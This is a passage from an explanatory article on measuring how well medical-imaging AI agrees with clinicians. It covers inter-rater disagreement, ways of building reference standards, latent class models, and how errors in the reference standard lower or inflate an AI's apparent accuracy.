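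The protocol uses a suitable statistic, but its test is too easy to pass. It treats a statistically significant correlation as evidence that the models' scores are similar to the clinicians' consensus. As Bland and Altman observe, it would be surprising if two measures of the same thing were unrelated, so a significant correlation is weak evidence of agreement. The size of the correlation and its confidence interval are more informative. But the correlation can be high even if the models make a serious error, such as placing one very ill patient near the end of the queue.

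Developers can also use correlation as an early check before calibrating a program's scores to the clinicians' scale. If r is high and the points follow a straight line, they can estimate the line from one group of patients and use it to convert the AI's scores. In the retinal example, subtracting one grade would correct the software fault. If r is low, adding a constant or changing the scale will not raise it, and no conversion that keeps the patients in the same order will raise Spearman's correlation. After calibration, developers still need to measure the differences between the AI's and clinicians' scores in new patients, because a line fitted to one group may not suit another.

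## How much do clinicians disagree, and how is a reference standard made from their grades?

Kappa, correlation and sensitivity all compare an AI with clinicians' grades, but clinicians often grade the same image differently. Researchers then have to decide which grade to treat as correct, and their choice can change the AI's score.

### Disagreement between clinicians and on repeat reading

Ductal carcinoma in situ is an early breast cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts. In *Deep learning-based grading of ductal carcinoma in situ in breast histopathology images* (Wetstein, Stathonikos and colleagues, 2021), two pathologists and a pathology assistant independently graded 1,001 such lesions from 1 to 3. Quadratic kappa was 0.58, 0.50 and 0.42 for the three pairs. One observer gave grade 2 to 48% of the lesions, and the others gave it to 69% and 75%. Those last two observers agreed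 on grade 2 for 563 lesions, not many more than the 519 expected by chance.

The observers agreed better on patients' grades, with kappas of 0.72 to 0.77, than on the grades of single lesions. A patient's grade was the highest grade given to any of their lesions. The 50 patients had an average of 20 lesions each, so many disagreements about single lesions did not change the patient's grade.

Radiologists also disagree about chest X-rays, the most common type of radiological image. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021), nine board-certified radiologists checked 1,100 X-rays from Indian hospitals for six findings. Krippendorff's alpha between two radiologists ranged from 0.18 for lung nodules to 0.51 for fractures and enlarged hearts.

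Clinicians don't always agree with their own earlier readings either. In *Accuracy and reliability of the AO/OTA classification for tibial shaft fractures*, two senior and two junior raters classified 101 X-rays of broken shinbones and later repeated the task. Each rater's kappa with their own earlier answers was between 0.50 and 0.61. Kappa was about the same between the two seniors (0.54) and between the two juniors (0.55), but only 0.22 to 0.31 between a senior and a junior. The seniors and juniors may have applied the classification differently, although the confidence intervals are wide.

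How consistently readers repeat their own scores depends on the task. In *Image Quality of 1.5 T MRI Using Dual‐Type Deep Learning Reconstruction*, readers scored the quality of MRI scans, with kappas of 0.82 to 0.95 for repeat readings by the same reader and −0.04 to 0.71 between readers. *Intra‐ and interobserver agreement of proposed objective transvaginal ultrasound image‐quality scoring system* reports repeat kappas of only 0.53 to 0.72 for six raters who scored the quality of 150 ultrasound images twice.

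A clinician can also be consistent but usually wrong. In *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, two ophthalmologists checked 30 photographs of premature babies' retinas for plus disease, a widening and twisting of the blood vessels. Full eye examinations had identified it in 18 cases. From the photographs alone, one ophthalmologist recognised one of the 18 and the other recognised none. When they saw ten of the photographs again, both gave each one the same severity grade as before. This consistency was easy to achieve because they had rated 26 and 29 of the 30 photographs healthy.

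### Why clinicians disagree

Clinicians sometimes disagree because one of them overlooks something faint. In the study by Duggan and colleagues, radiologists who had missed a subtle fracture that another radiologist noticed generally accepted it once they knew where to look. In the retinal study, ophthalmologists most often erred by missing microaneurysms or confusing artefacts with lesions. A speck of dust on a camera lens can leave the same mark on many photographs and mislead graders each time.

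Other disagreements come from vague grade boundaries. The grading system that Wetstein and colleagues used defines intermediate cell nuclei as neither low nor high grade, so each observer has to decide where the intermediate grade begins and ends. Krause and colleagues report that it was unclear on the retinal scale whether some images with many haemorrhages were moderate or severe. The three specialists agreed on more precise definitions, which resolved many of their disagreements. They also said they had graded more precisely than doctors usually do in practice.

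Some images are hard for both AI and clinicians. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks of five designs to diagnose skin lesions and collected images that all of them got wrong. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then diagnosed 190 of these images and 80 that all the networks had got right. Kappa between the dermatologists' majority diagnosis and the dataset's labels was 0.61 for the images the networks got right and 0.08 for those they got wrong. The dermatologists also agreed less with each other on the images the networks got wrong, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28 compared with 0.46.

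Cino and colleagues identify poor image quality as a main cause, but the dermatologists had trouble with blur or low quality in only 18 of the 270 images. Wrong labels may be another cause. If an image has the wrong label, a network that diagnoses it correctly appears to be wrong, so the image is likely to end up in the hard group.

Clinicians may also disagree because some lack clinical information. A white patch on a chest X-ray may be infection, fluid or bleeding, and radiologists often use the patient's history to decide which. Graders who see only the image may reasonably choose a different label from the doctor who treated the patient.

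### Consistent labels that measure something else

In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the labels matters. They collected 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge University Hospitals and the reports that radiologists had written for the patients' care. Two consultant radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports or the patients' histories, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two consultants labelled the reports without seeing the images, recording whether each report described a finding as present, absent or uncertain.

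The table gives quadratic kappas for the four most common findings. Atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung, and consolidation is the filling of its air spaces with fluid or other material. Lung opacity is a broad term for any unusually dense area, and pleural effusion is fluid around the lung.

| Finding | Between the two image annotators | Between the two report annotators | Between final image labels and report labels |
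|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atelectasis | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23–0.25 |
| Consolidation | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.22–0.24 |
| Lung opacity | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.40–0.43 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.54–0.56 |

Consolidation had the highest agreement between report annotators and the lowest between reports and images. The annotators' kappa of 0.94 shows that two people can reliably find the same statement in a text, not that consolidation is visible on the X-ray. The radiologist who wrote the report could use the patient's history to decide that a dense area was consolidation, while someone who saw only the image might label the same area as lung opacity. In 63% of the cases where a report described consolidation, the final image label was not positive. Atelectasis showed the opposite pattern, with 75% of the cases that had a positive image label having no positive label from the report.

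Fytas and colleagues then tested 34 versions of AI models against both sets of labels. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the finding a higher score than one without it. For consolidation, the best model on the image labels had an AUC of 0.90 on those labels but 0.77 on the report labels, where it ranked 13th. For atelectasis, the model that ranked first on the report labels ranked ninth on the image labels.

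Unlike the leader, the 12 models that overtook it on consolidation had all received extra training on about 13,000 X-rays from the Cambridge hospitals, with labels that a program had extracted from the reports. Testing against reports from the same hospitals may therefore have favored models that had learned how the radiologists there write. The change in rank also exaggerates the difference in performance, since the best AUC on the report labels was only 0.81.

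Across all models, the two rankings for consolidation were still similar, with a Spearman correlation of 0.88 to 0.89. For pleural effusion, which is easier to recognise without a history, the correlation was about 0.96. But for atelectasis it was only about 0.21 among the fine-tuned models that had learned from both images and text, a group that included several of the best performers. A hospital choosing among those models could easily pick a different one depending on which labels it used.

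Even labels taken from two parts of the same report can differ. In 735 cases from a public collection, Fytas and colleagues labelled the "findings" section, which describes what the radiologist saw, separately from the "impression", which interprets it. The kappa between the two sets of labels averaged 0.34 for the four main findings.

They conclude that neither images nor reports are always the better source of labels. Labels from images suit a test of whether a program detects what is visible, and labels from reports suit a test of whether it matches a doctor's interpretation in context. Readers need to know which kind a study used. However, *Reference standard methodology in the clinical evaluation of AI chest X-ray algorithms* (Duncan, Kidd and colleagues, 2025), a review of AI for detecting lung cancer, found that 37% of the studies did not fully report their reference standard.

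### Single experts, majority votes and arbitration

The simplest reference standard is one expert's opinion. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes researchers who had several experts' outlines of a lesion but kept only the most experienced expert's. The reference then contains all of that person's errors and habits. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) points out that a program trained on one person's labels also learns that person's version of the standard.

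A majority vote among three graders removes errors that only one of them makes. Suppose each grader detects 75% of diseased cases and wrongly flags 2% of healthy ones, and their errors are independent. The majority will detect 84% of diseased cases and wrongly flag about 0.1% of healthy ones. Counting a case as diseased if any grader flags it would detect 98% of diseased cases but wrongly flag 6% of healthy ones.

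With three or more grades, a vote can also end without a majority. Wetstein and colleagues assigned grade 2 when their observers chose three different grades. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* used the average of the radiologists' grades on a five-category scale from 1 (normal) to 5 (critical). If three radiologists chose normal, urgent (4) and critical, the average would be 3.3, which is closest to "clinically relevant" (3), a category none of them chose.

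In arbitration, a senior clinician decides the disputed cases. The protocol *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence-assisted image analysis on the diagnostic accuracy* has two radiologists mark fractures on 500 X-rays and a more senior one settle their disagreements, with a meeting if any remain. Arbitration saves the senior's time, but the senior never sees an error that both radiologists made.

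Arbitration can also turn one person's opinion into the reference standard. In the Cambridge study, one annotator found atelectasis on 44 X-rays and the other on 165. After arbitration, the numbers of positive, uncertain and negative labels exactly matched the second annotator's. A neural network given only the two annotators' labels could reproduce the final labels with a kappa of 1.00. The senior radiologist therefore seems to have sided with the second annotator every time. That annotator may have been right, but the final labels for atelectasis do not add an independent opinion on each image.

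### What adjudication changes

The specialists in the retinal study first graded alone and then discussed their disagreements, so Krause and colleagues could compare the grades before and after adjudication. The table gives results for moderate or worse disease, except for kappa, which covers all five grades.

| Grades before discussion | Sensitivity | Specificity | Quadratic kappa with adjudicated grades |
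|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Specialist A | 74.6% | 99.1% | 0.82 |
| Specialist B | 74.4% | 99.3% | 0.80 |
| Specialist C | 82.1% | 99.3% | 0.91 |
| Majority of the three | 88.1% | 99.4% | 0.91 |

The majority missed 25 of the 210 cases of moderate or worse disease (11.9%) and graded 22 of those 25 as free of retinopathy. Adjudication changed the majority's grade for 113 of the 1,813 images, raising 97 grades and lowering 16. These figures exclude any errors on which all three graders agreed.

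Specialist C's original grades were much closer to the final ones than A's or B's. C may have been the best grader or the most persuasive one, and the table does not show which.

The reference standard also affected how much the algorithm appeared to improve during development. Krause and colleagues compared three versions by their AUC for moderate or worse disease.

| Version of the algorithm | AUC against specialists' majority | AUC against adjudicated grades |
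|---|---:|---:|
| Original model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Original model with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The original model scored slightly better against the majority grades than against the adjudicated grades, while the final model scored the same against both. The total improvement was therefore 0.034 when measured against the majority grades and 0.044 against the adjudicated grades.

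For mild or worse disease, the choice of reference mattered more. Higher resolution raised the AUC by less than 0.01 against the majority grades, but from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades. A likely reason is that a microaneurysm could occupy a single pixel or less in the low-resolution images and about seven pixels in the high-resolution ones. If the majority had missed a microaneurysm, a model that detected it would have appeared wrong.

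Adjudication is expensive, but developers don't have to use it for every image. Krause and colleagues trained their final model on about 1.7 million images with ordinary grades. They used adjudicated grades for only 3,737 other images, to guide choices such as image resolution.

Discussion can lead graders to agree without making their answer more accurate. To find out whether different panels would reach the same answer, Duggan and colleagues had two separate panels of three radiologists grade each chest X-ray. Panel members discussed disagreements through anonymous written comments, to limit the influence of senior or forceful colleagues. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between two individuals and between the two panels.

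| Finding | Two individuals | Panels: majority vote | Panels: positive if anyone says so | Panels: after discussion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

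Voting helped with every finding, but discussion clearly helped only with fractures and fluid in the lungs. For fractures, accepting any radiologist's positive answer worked as well as discussion. This fits the observation that most disagreements about fractures came from oversights.

Panels can also reach opposite answers. After discussing the same X-ray, one panel decided that a lung had collapsed and the other decided that it had not. After discussion, one panel still reported more positives than the other for every finding except fractures. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that another panel would agree.

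Retinal specialists have had higher agreement scores. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), four panels adjudicated 499 images online, and their quadratic kappas with a panel that met in person were 0.92 to 0.96. These values are not directly comparable with the chest X-ray results because quadratic kappa gives partial credit for neighbouring grades. Panels that also recorded the specific features they saw reached agreement in fewer rounds.

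### Estimating each grader's errors

Statistical models can combine grades without a discussion, and can give more weight to better graders. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method in 1979. It treats the true grade as unknown and estimates it together with each grader's error rates:

1. Give each image a provisional probability for each true grade, for example the share of graders who chose it.
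2. Use these probabilities to estimate how common each grade is and how often each grader gives each answer for each true grade. This produces a confusion matrix for every grader.
3. Recalculate each image's probabilities. For each possible true grade, multiply how common it is by the probability that each grader would have given the answer they gave. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
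4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose 20% of patients are diseased, and the model estimates that graders A and B each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%. Grader C has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. If C calls an image diseased and the others call it healthy, step 3 gives

diseased: 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.0288

healthy: 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.0065

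The probability of disease is 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0065) = 82%, so the model's result matches C's grade, while a majority vote would result in a grade of healthy.

Multiplying the graders' probabilities assumes that their errors are independent once the true grade is known, so B is no more likely to miss a diseased case when A has missed it. If B always gave the same answer as A, B's answer would add no information, and the probability of disease would be 91%. The problem is worse in step 2. If two graders miss the same kind of lesion, the model can treat their agreement as evidence that they are right and lower its estimate of the accuracy of a third who sees it.

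Clinicians' errors often cluster on the same images. The dermatologists who graded Cino and colleagues' hard images agreed with one another more than their majority agreed with the labels, which suggests that they shared some errors. But treating errors as independent is sometimes a reasonable approximation. In the retinal study, three ophthalmologists each found about 75% of moderate or worse cases. Their majority found 84%, and it would have found about 85% if their misses had been independent.

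The model also needs enough graders. With two graders and a yes-or-no question, the data contain three independent proportions, but the model must estimate five numbers: the prevalence and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Many combinations of these numbers therefore fit the data equally well. With three graders, there are seven independent proportions and seven unknowns, which is just enough.

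Fytas and colleagues tested the Dawid-Skene method with two image annotators, comparing its results with the senior radiologist's decisions. The method's kappa was 0.23 for atelectasis and 0.60 for consolidation. A simple rule that marked a finding present if either annotator did had a kappa of about 0.90 for both. This evidence against the method is weak because there were only two annotators and the senior radiologist apparently preferred one of them on atelectasis.

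Similar models exist for lesion outlines. One is STAPLE, which estimates the true outline by weighting each annotator's drawing by their estimated sensitivity and specificity. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* describes it as very influential.

### Keeping the spread of opinions

A single final grade can hide uncertainty. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) points out that a majority label treats a two-to-one vote the same as a unanimous one. An AI's score then drops as much for giving the minority's grade as for contradicting all three experts.

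A soft label records the share of graders who chose each grade. If two graders choose "moderate" and one chooses "mild", the image's label is two thirds moderate and one third mild. Researchers can train a program on these shares and evaluate it with versions of the AUC that accept probabilities as labels. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a broader proposal by Cabitza and colleagues for "perspectivist" reference standards, which preserve disagreement as information.

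Some evidence suggests that disagreement between observers is useful. Cheplygina and Pluim (2018), in *Crowd disagreement about medical images is informative*, used crowd workers' descriptions of skin lesions to predict which were melanomas. The average description predicted best, but measures of the workers' disagreement were also informative. Wetstein and colleagues trained their program to predict both the majority grade and how many observers had chosen it. On validation data, it outperformed a version trained only on the majority grade.

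Some researchers remove disputed images instead. *Explainable Fundus Image Curation and Lesion Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy* (Mihai and Groza, 2025) excludes annotators who disagree with too many colleagues, and then images on which the remaining annotators still agree poorly. This may produce cleaner training data, but in a test set it removes cases that clinicians find difficult, so a program may score better than it would in a clinic.

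Soft labels record an oversight as uncertainty. If one of three radiologists notices a fracture and the others agree once they see it, a label of "one third fractured" is wrong. A soft label describes the evidence better for fluid in the lungs, where radiologists may still disagree after a discussion. Researchers could therefore have the radiologists discuss their disagreements first and use soft labels only for those that remain.

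Panels differ in how readily they express doubt, so letting them record it is only a partial solution. Duggan and colleagues allowed radiologists to answer "hedge" for nodules. One panel often hedged where the other said "absent". The analysis counted a hedge as "present", so agreement between the panels fell after discussion.

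## How do errors in the reference standard lower or raise an AI's score?

Suppose an AI is always right, and researchers test it on 10,000 images, of which 11.6% show disease. Their reference standard is one clinician with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%, about the same as ophthalmologist A in the retinal study. The clinician recognises 870 of the 1,160 diseased images and wrongly flags 88 of the 8,840 healthy ones.

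| Clinician's grade | AI: diseased | AI: healthy | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diseased | 870 | 88 | 958 |
| Healthy | 290 | 8,752 | 9,042 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

The AI appears to miss 88 of 958 cases, for a sensitivity of 90.8%. It also appears to raise 290 false alarms, for a specificity of 96.8%. Observed agreement is 0.962 and chance agreement is 0.810, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.810) / (1 − 0.810) = 0.80. Kappa is 0.20 below 1 entirely because of the clinician's errors. Most of the AI's apparent mistakes are diseased images that the clinician missed.

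### Independent errors lower the score

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives a general formula for the sensitivity that researchers will observe:

apparent sensitivity = [D × Seᵣ × Se + H × (1 − Spᵣ) × (1 − Sp)] / [D × Seᵣ + H × (1 − Spᵣ)]

D and H are the true numbers of diseased and healthy patients, Se and Sp are the AI's true sensitivity and specificity, and Seᵣ and Spᵣ are those of the reference standard. The formula assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the reference standard's errors.

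For a perfect AI, the formula reduces to the share of the clinician's positive grades that are correct, which depends on prevalence. Against the same clinician, a perfect AI would have an apparent sensitivity of 99% and an apparent specificity of 80% if half of the images showed disease. If only 2% did, its apparent sensitivity would be 60% and its apparent specificity 99%. Apparent sensitivity and specificity therefore vary with prevalence when the reference is imperfect, even if neither grader's true error rates change.

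The psychologist Charles Spearman described the same effect for correlations in 1904. His attenuation formula is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of one score × reliability of the other)

If the true correlation is 0.95 and the reliability of the scores is 0.90 for the AI and 0.70 for one clinician, the observed correlation will be 0.95 × √(0.90 × 0.70) = 0.75. Averaging the scores of three such clinicians would raise their reliability to 0.875 and the observed correlation to 0.84. These observed correlations come from Spearman's formula, which assumes independent errors.

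The formula also works for yes-or-no grades. Two clinicians who each have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 99%, and who err independently, would have a kappa of 0.65 with each other at a prevalence of 11.6%. If that kappa is taken as the reliability of one clinician's grades, an AI with independent errors could reach a correlation of at most √0.65, or about 0.80, with those grades. An AI that made no errors would also have a kappa of about 0.80 with them.

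For chest X-rays, the limit can be much lower. Duggan and colleagues found alphas between individual radiologists of 0.18 for lung nodules and 0.51 for fractures. If the radiologists' errors were independent, these alphas would limit even a perfect AI to a correlation with one radiologist of about 0.42 for nodules and 0.71 for fractures. A clearly higher correlation would suggest that the AI shared some of the radiologists' errors.

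### Shared errors raise the score

An AI that copied the clinician would match every grade, including the wrong grades for the 290 cases the clinician missed. The table compares this AI with a perfect AI and with one that has the same error rates as the clinician but makes its errors independently.

| AI | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | Kappa with clinician |
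|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 0.80 |
| As accurate as the clinician, independent errors | 75% | 99% | 68.2% | 96.6% | 0.65 |
| Copy of the clinician | 75% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The AI that copies the clinician on every image scores higher than the perfect AI, although it misses a quarter of the diseased cases. An AI that copied the clinician on only a random 44% of the images and made independent errors on the rest would also score slightly higher than the perfect one.

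Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, compares independent and correlated reference errors in one example. A program with 80% sensitivity and specificity classifies 1,000 cases, 10% of them positive, and the reference standard is 90% accurate for both positive and negative cases. The program's apparent sensitivity is 50% if the reference's errors are independent of the program's, but 94% if every reference error falls on a case that the program also gets wrong. Foody also shows that a program no better than a coin toss can reach a correlation of up to 0.65 with a reference that is wrong 30% of the time, if the program makes the same mistakes.

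Errors that only partly overlap can also have a large effect. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test detects half of the patients with typhoid and never gives a false positive. A new test that truly detects 80% of patients with typhoid appears to detect 80% if its results are independent of the reference test's results in those patients, but 96% if the two sets of results have a correlation of 0.4.

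Errors shared with the reference standard can also distort a comparison between an AI and a clinician. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated two tests compared with the same imperfect reference. The difference between their sensitivities or specificities was strongly biased only when one test shared the reference's errors and the other did not. An AI trained on the reference graders' labels could have an advantage over a clinician from another hospital because it shares those graders' errors.

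### Learning the graders' errors

Shwartzman, Gazit and colleagues (2019), in *The Worrisome Impact of an Inter-rater Bias on Neural Network Training*, trained two versions of the same neural network design to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, each on a different expert's outlines. They measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes.

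| Source of training outlines | Dice score against expert 1 | Dice score against expert 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expert 1 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Expert 2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

The experts' outlines had a Dice score of 0.73 with each other, so each network matched the expert who supplied its training labels better than the other expert did. The networks also differed more consistently than the experts did. Expert 1 marked less lesion tissue than expert 2 in 15 of 21 brains, while the network trained on expert 1's outlines marked less than the other network in 20. The study was small, but a similar pattern appeared in scans of bleeding in the brain.

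An AI can gain a similar advantage when another program supplies the reference. *False Confidence* (2026) compared one program's outlines of the cervical spine with two sets of reference outlines for the same 76 images. The average Dice score was 0.897 against experts' outlines but 0.973 against those of a second program, which was trained partly on the same expert labels as the first.

Errors that an AI has learned from its training labels are also hard to find by checking where the two disagree. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found that these disagreements understate severe label bias when the model has learned to reproduce it.

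However, using the same type of label for training and testing does not always raise the score. Most of the chest X-ray models that Fytas and colleagues tested had learned from radiologists' reports, yet their average AUC for consolidation was higher against the image labels (0.77) than against the report labels (0.71), possibly because the models did not have the patients' histories.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

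Graders can also copy the AI's errors if they see its output before grading. The earlier table includes an AI that is as accurate as the clinician but makes independent errors. If the clinician saw this AI's grades and adopted them in half of the cases where the two would have disagreed, kappa would rise from 0.65 to 0.82, even though neither would have become more accurate.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students without medical training whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed arthritis, before and after they saw an AI's answers. The AI had learned from the labels of the public collection that supplied the X-rays. After seeing its output, the students changed 184 of about 2,550 answers to match the collection's label and 59 to contradict it. Of the net gain of 125 matches, 90 came from 23 images that a panel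 of one radiologist and two trainees later judged too ambiguous to call healthy or diseased.

The students' accuracy against the collection's labels was 60.4% without the AI and 65.3% with it. On the 27 images that the panel considered clear, their accuracy against the panel's grades was 78.4% without the AI and 80.8% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The AI therefore seemed to help most on images where the correct answer was least certain.

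The study did not find that the AI had learned the collection's mistakes. The AI matched the collection's label on 17 of the 28 images where the panel disagreed with that label (61%), and on 18 of the other 22 (82%). But the researchers chose images to include a fixed number of each type of AI error, so the sample can't be used to determine which errors the AI usually makes. The panel is also a weak check on the collection's labels, since its members' Fleiss' kappa on the five-grade scale was only 0.18 before discussion.

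Evidence from pathologists is less direct. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, analysed the labels of five readers who had looked for cell nuclei in breast cancer images, first without an algorithm's suggestions and later with them. A reader's agreement with an AI about a given location changed in 19.6% of cases, but average agreement was 54.7% both times because changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

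That AI was a different algorithm from the one that made the suggestions, so the result does not rule out a shift towards the algorithm the readers saw. The readers also labelled the images without assistance first, so practice may have caused some of the changes. The safest design is to have graders record their reference grades before they see any AI output.

### Correcting for known error rates

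If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can reverse the calculation. Sherwin's equations are equivalent to an older method by Staquet and colleagues, which estimates the AI's sensitivity as

true sensitivity = (P × Spᵣ − b) / (R − N × (1 − Spᵣ))

P is the number of images the AI flags, b is the number only the AI flags, R is the number the reference flags, and N is the total number of images. For the perfect AI, the formula gives (1,160 × 0.99 − 290) / (958 − 100) = 858 / 858 = 100%, which is correct.

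Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can ruin the correction when disease is uncommon. If researchers assumed the clinician's specificity was 98% instead of 99%, the same formula would give a sensitivity of 112%.

In Sherwin's worked example, a test appears to have a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80% in 110 patients. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, the test's corrected values are 91% and 86%. If the reference standard has a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 90%, Sherwin reports corrected values of 85% and 100%. But the equations actually give a specificity of 101.5%, so those assumptions do not quite fit the data.

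When the AI shares the reference standard's errors, the correction moves its score further from the true value. For the AI that copies the clinician, the formula turns an apparent sensitivity of 100% into 111%, although the true value is 75%. Dividing a correlation by Spearman's square root has the same flaw, because it raises a value that shared errors have already inflated.

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) tested the Staquet method in simulations. The method was accurate when errors were independent, apart from occasional impossible values at prevalences below 10% or above 90%. Both it and a rival method by Brenner failed when the tests shared more than a few errors. In one real dataset, on a test for precancerous cells, the Staquet method raised the sensitivity estimate from 65% to 89%, while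 Brenner's lowered it to 50%. Reports should therefore state the method and the assumed error rates beside any corrected figure.

### Estimating error rates without a correct answer

Often nobody knows the clinician's error rates. Latent class models, such as the Dawid-Skene method, can estimate them from the graders' answers, but not when there are only two graders and one group of patients. The table gives three explanations that produce the same counts as the perfect AI and the fallible clinician, even if we assume that the graders' errors are independent.

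| Explanation | Diseased images | AI's sensitivity | AI's specificity | Clinician's sensitivity | Clinician's specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The AI is always right | 11.6% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 99% |
| The clinician is always right | 9.6% | 90.8% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Neither flags healthy images | 12.8% | 90.8% | 100% | 75% | 100% |

More images of the same kind would not distinguish the three explanations, because all three predict the same proportions in any sample from this population. Researchers have to add an assumption, such as a known specificity, or collect a different kind of data.

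Hui and Walter proposed in 1980 to use two populations with different prevalences. Each population provides three independent proportions, which gives six proportions to estimate six unknowns, namely the two prevalences and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the AI is always right and a second hospital has a prevalence of 30%. The clinician would flag 2,320 of 10,000 images there, including 70 that the AI does not flag. Under either of the other explanations, 214 of those 2,320 images would be ones the AI had not flagged, so the second hospital's data would rule both out.

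The method requires each grader's error rates to be the same in both populations, which is doubtful for images. The retinal algorithm's specificity, for example, depended on how many patients had mild disease. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) tried the Hui-Walter method on two programs that classified breast tumours and compared its estimates with the true error rates. Three of the four were within about three percentage points, but the fourth was off by ten.

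Adding graders helps only if their errors are independent. Three graders provide just enough data for the estimates, but not enough to test that assumption. Four graders provide 15 proportions for nine unknowns, which leaves six checks. Passing such checks does not prove independence, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) points out. Researchers can build shared errors into the model, but *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* (Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe, 2021) notes that the extra unknowns can leave too little information for a unique answer.

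A tuberculosis study from South Africa shows how much the assumption can matter. In *Evaluation of tuberculosis diagnostic test accuracy using Bayesian latent class analysis*, Keter, Lynen and colleagues (2023) combined results from six tests in 4,976 people. Three of the tests, a radiologist's reading and two versions of an AI program, relied on the same chest X-rays. The other three were symptoms, a genetic test of sputum and a bacterial culture.

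| Estimate | All errors independent | Dependence among people with tuberculosis only | Dependence among people without it as well |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prevalence of tuberculosis | 18.6% | 20.5% | 1.1% |
| Newer AI version: sensitivity | 88.2% | 83.0% | 79.7% |
| Newer AI version: specificity | 98.4% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| Culture: sensitivity | 11.5% | 5.6% | 76.1% |

Old scars and other lung diseases can mislead both radiologists and AI. When the statistical model assumed that errors were independent, it apparently counted their agreement on abnormal X-rays as evidence of tuberculosis, which made the AI look nearly perfect and the culture nearly useless. When the model allowed errors to be dependent in people without tuberculosis, it gave a plausible prevalence, close to the 1.5% of participants who had a positive genetic test or culture.

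Deviance, a measure of misfit, was 5,025 for the model with a prevalence of 20.5% and 5,017 for the one with 1.1%. Readers could tell little from the statistical fit alone and needed medical knowledge to see that the first result was absurd.

### Re-reading a sample with a better test

Researchers can avoid many of these assumptions by giving some patients a more accurate test. They should include cases on which the AI and the clinician agree, because the two can share an error only in those cases. An AI that copies the clinician's grades never disagrees with the clinician, so re-examining only disagreements would reveal none of its errors.

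Suppose researchers instead take random samples of 500 of the 9,042 images that both graders call healthy and 200 of the 958 that both call diseased. If the better test is always right, it should find about 16 diseased patients in the first sample and 182 in the second. Scaling these results up to all 10,000 images gives about 289 missed cases and 872 detected ones, for a sensitivity of 75%.

The estimate is imprecise because few patients in the first sample are diseased. The uncertainty in that sample alone means the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 83%. A larger sample would narrow the range, but most of the extra tests would be on healthy people. The better test should also use information from outside the original image, such as a full eye examination or a tissue sample.

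## Does matching clinicians' agreement with one another show that an AI is as good as a clinician?

When nobody knows which grades are wrong, researchers often compare an AI's agreement with clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with one another. The argument for this benchmark is that an image's grade can already depend on which clinician is on duty. If replacing one of those clinicians with an AI would add no further variation, patients would face no more uncertainty than they do now, so by this argument the AI is fit to join the group. The benchmark requires no error-free reference standard, and it does not demand more agreement from the AI than clinicians can reach themselves.

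Matching clinicians' agreement with one another shows that an AI is as good as a clinician only if researchers measure AI-clinician and clinician-clinician agreement in the same way, and the clinicians are good enough to be worth matching.

### Agreement with a consensus

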